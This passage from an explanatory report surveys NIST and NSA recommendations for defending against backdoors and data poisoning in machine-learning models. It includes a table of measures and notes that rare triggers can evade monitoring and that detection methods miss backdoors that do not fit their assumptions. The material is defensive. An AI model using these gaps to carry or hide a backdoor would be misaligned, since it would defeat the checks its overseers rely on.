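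In their vocabulary of attacks, published by NIST, Vassilev and colleagues (2025) describe backdoor defenses that filter training data, reconstruct triggers, and inspect and repair finished models. They warn that most of these methods were developed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and they call protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

| Recommendation | Source | Does it address backdoors directly? |
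|---|---|---|
| Records of data origin | NSA and NIST | No, but they help trace poisoned examples |
| Hashes and signed datasets | NSA | No, they reveal later changes to the data |
| Several distinct models | NSA | No, but they help if the models do not share the poison |
| Monitoring inputs and outputs | NSA | No, and a rare trigger may not affect the averages |
| Trigger reconstruction and model inspection | NIST | Yes, mostly for fixed triggers |
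| Treating the model as untrusted | NIST | It limits the damage from any harmful output |

NIST also cites research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. The accidental trigger in Cylance's antivirus product is a practical example of such a natural pattern. Detection methods have to assume something about the backdoor, such as a fixed trigger or an unusually strong effect, and can miss one that does not fit those assumptions.

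Treating a model as untrusted avoids this problem because it does not depend on finding the backdoor. For a triage model, this means deciding in advance which alerts it may never close by itself.
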